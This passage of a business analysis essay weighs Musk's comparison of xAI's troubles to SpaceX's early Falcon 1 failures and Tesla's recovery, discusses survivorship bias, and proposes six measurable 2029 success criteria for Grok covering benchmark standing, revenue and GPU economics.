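An episode from the training of Grok 3 resembles the Falcon 1 story more closely. An xAI engineer described it at the company's February all-hands meeting, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026). The training software stopped working properly once it ran on about 30,000 chips, and the team had to rewrite almost half of it. Only about 15 people worked on pre-training at the time, around seven of them on the training system, and they got 100,000 chips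 working together.

At the same meeting, Musk made an argument that suits xAI better than the one he chose in May. He said a technology company's "velocity and acceleration" matter more than its position at any moment, and that the fastest company will end up leading. On the Artificial Analysis index of test scores, Grok's distance from the leader shrank from 18 points in June to 2 in August. xAI was moving faster than its rivals that summer, but it didn't keep up that pace in the autumn.

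### One survivor

SpaceX is famous because it recovered from three failed launches. Founders who ask for patience rarely mention the companies that closed after similar failures, so SpaceX's success provides almost no evidence of how often such companies survive.

At SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026, Musk said he had originally given the company "less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all". If that estimate was right, people who expected SpaceX to fail were being reasonable, even though they turned out to be wrong. The same prediction about another company with similar odds would usually be correct.

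For example, NASA's cargo program funded SpaceX and a second company, Rocketplane Kistler, which received about $39 million and didn't get past the early stages. A Rocketplane founder could have asked for three more years in the same words as Musk. Two companies are too few to calculate a success rate from, but NASA evidently expected some of its partners to fail.

In the rocket-company example, too, early failures never raise a company's chances, though they lower them only slightly. Musk's critics may therefore be too confident, but his supporters still have no reason to treat xAI's troubles as a sign of later success.

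SpaceX also had continuity that xAI lacks, which is a better reason to doubt the comparison than the size of xAI's loss. SpaceX learned something specific from each Falcon 1 failure and used it on the next rocket within months. xAI has lost all its founders except Musk and much of its pre-training team. The new staff may be just as good, but they didn't go through the earlier failures.

### The Tesla parallel

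In March, Musk had already compared the rebuilding of xAI to an earlier one at Tesla, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Tesla is in some ways a closer match for xAI than SpaceX is. It entered an industry full of large, well-funded companies, and it had to keep improving its product after the first success. But established carmakers were slow to take electric cars seriously, so Tesla had little direct competition for several years. xAI's competitors were already building large language models before xAI existed.

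Musk's role was also different. He may have been thinking of Tesla's troubles around 2008, but he became chief executive there that year and was partly repairing other people's work. He had been xAI's chief executive from the start.

Electrek (2026) rejected the appeal to Musk's record, writing that he "has lost his entrepreneurial magic". That was premature, since Grok nearly caught up with the leading models five months later. Electrek more usefully asked whether investors had known that xAI needed rebuilding, since less than six weeks after SpaceX bought the company, Musk admitted that it had been badly built. Tesla, as an investor in xAI, had reason to ask the same thing. Some Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk over xAI's founding, arguing that he had diverted talent and resources from Tesla.

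Two recoveries under the same owner are better evidence than one, and they suggest that Musk's persistence helps. But a forecast for xAI based on his record should also count the disappointments. SolarCity became a minor part of Tesla. X, which belongs to the AI segment, earned a fifth less from advertising in 2025 than in 2023. When Musk predicted that xAI would dominate by 2029, critics pointed to Tesla's long-delayed self-driving software, according to Teslarati.

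### What would count as success in 2029?

Musk's deadline of late May 2029 corresponds to late May 2008 in SpaceX's history, when two Falcon 1 rockets had failed, a third failure was about two months away, and the first success was four months away. If xAI is still struggling at the deadline, a supporter could say that SpaceX looked just as bad at that age and ask for more time, so the comparison can't serve as a test of xAI.

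A fair test of the comparison needs criteria that people can check. The table lists six proposed criteria for the end of May 2029 and compares them with what Musk has said.

| Criterion | Has Musk committed himself to it? |
|---|---|
| SpaceX has trained and released a new general-purpose model within the past year | Yes, by saying in May that he would never give up |
| Grok has scored within 5% of the leading model on an independent index for most of the past year | Loosely, by saying that "our AI will be great" |
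| Grok leads that index by more than the gap between second and fifth place | Yes in March 2026, when he predicted a huge lead by 2029; no in May |
| Revenue from Grok and Cursor covers their research and running costs, without rent or advertising | No |
| A GPU working for Grok earns more than a tenant would pay for it | He told staff in November that revenue per GPU was what mattered, but set no date |
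| SpaceX uses at least half its compute for its own products | He called an even split his aim in October |

The 5% limit in the second row is strict but realistic. Grok 4.5 missed it in July 2026, but Grok 4.6 met it in August. xAI has to stay within the limit for most of a year so that one well-timed release can't decide the question.

The fourth row follows a suggestion from INDmoney, which argues that the best signal will be how much Grok and Cursor earn independently of the rental contracts. Morgan Stanley expects Cursor to bring in $33 billion a year by 2030, but Cursor has also relied on competitors' models. Revenue from work that Claude or GPT does inside Cursor would show that SpaceX had bought a good software company, but it would be weak evidence about Grok. SpaceX would have to publish Grok's and Cursor's revenue separately for outsiders to apply the test properly.

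The fifth criterion quantifies Musk's remark to his staff. Under the June contract, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month for each GPU, or $46,200 a year. If SpaceX keeps 100,000 similar GPUs for Grok, they need to bring in more than $4.6 billion a year to earn more than they would if rented out at that rate.

Grok would probably have failed this test in the autumn of 2026. The segment's revenue apart from rent and advertising was at most $2 billion in the third quarter, or $8 billion a year, about the rent on 170,000 GPUs. The first Colossus site used about 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs, and SpaceX had 1,700 megawatts by the end of September. Even if tenants used half of that and the newer chips needed twice as much power each, SpaceX would still have had more than 300,000 GPUs for its own use. Some of them were training future models, which may earn money later, but Musk's rule applies to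 training too.

In his May posts, Musk committed to the first criterion and, less clearly, to the second. He could meet both in 2029 even if most of the segment's money still came from renting computers to the companies he had set out to beat.
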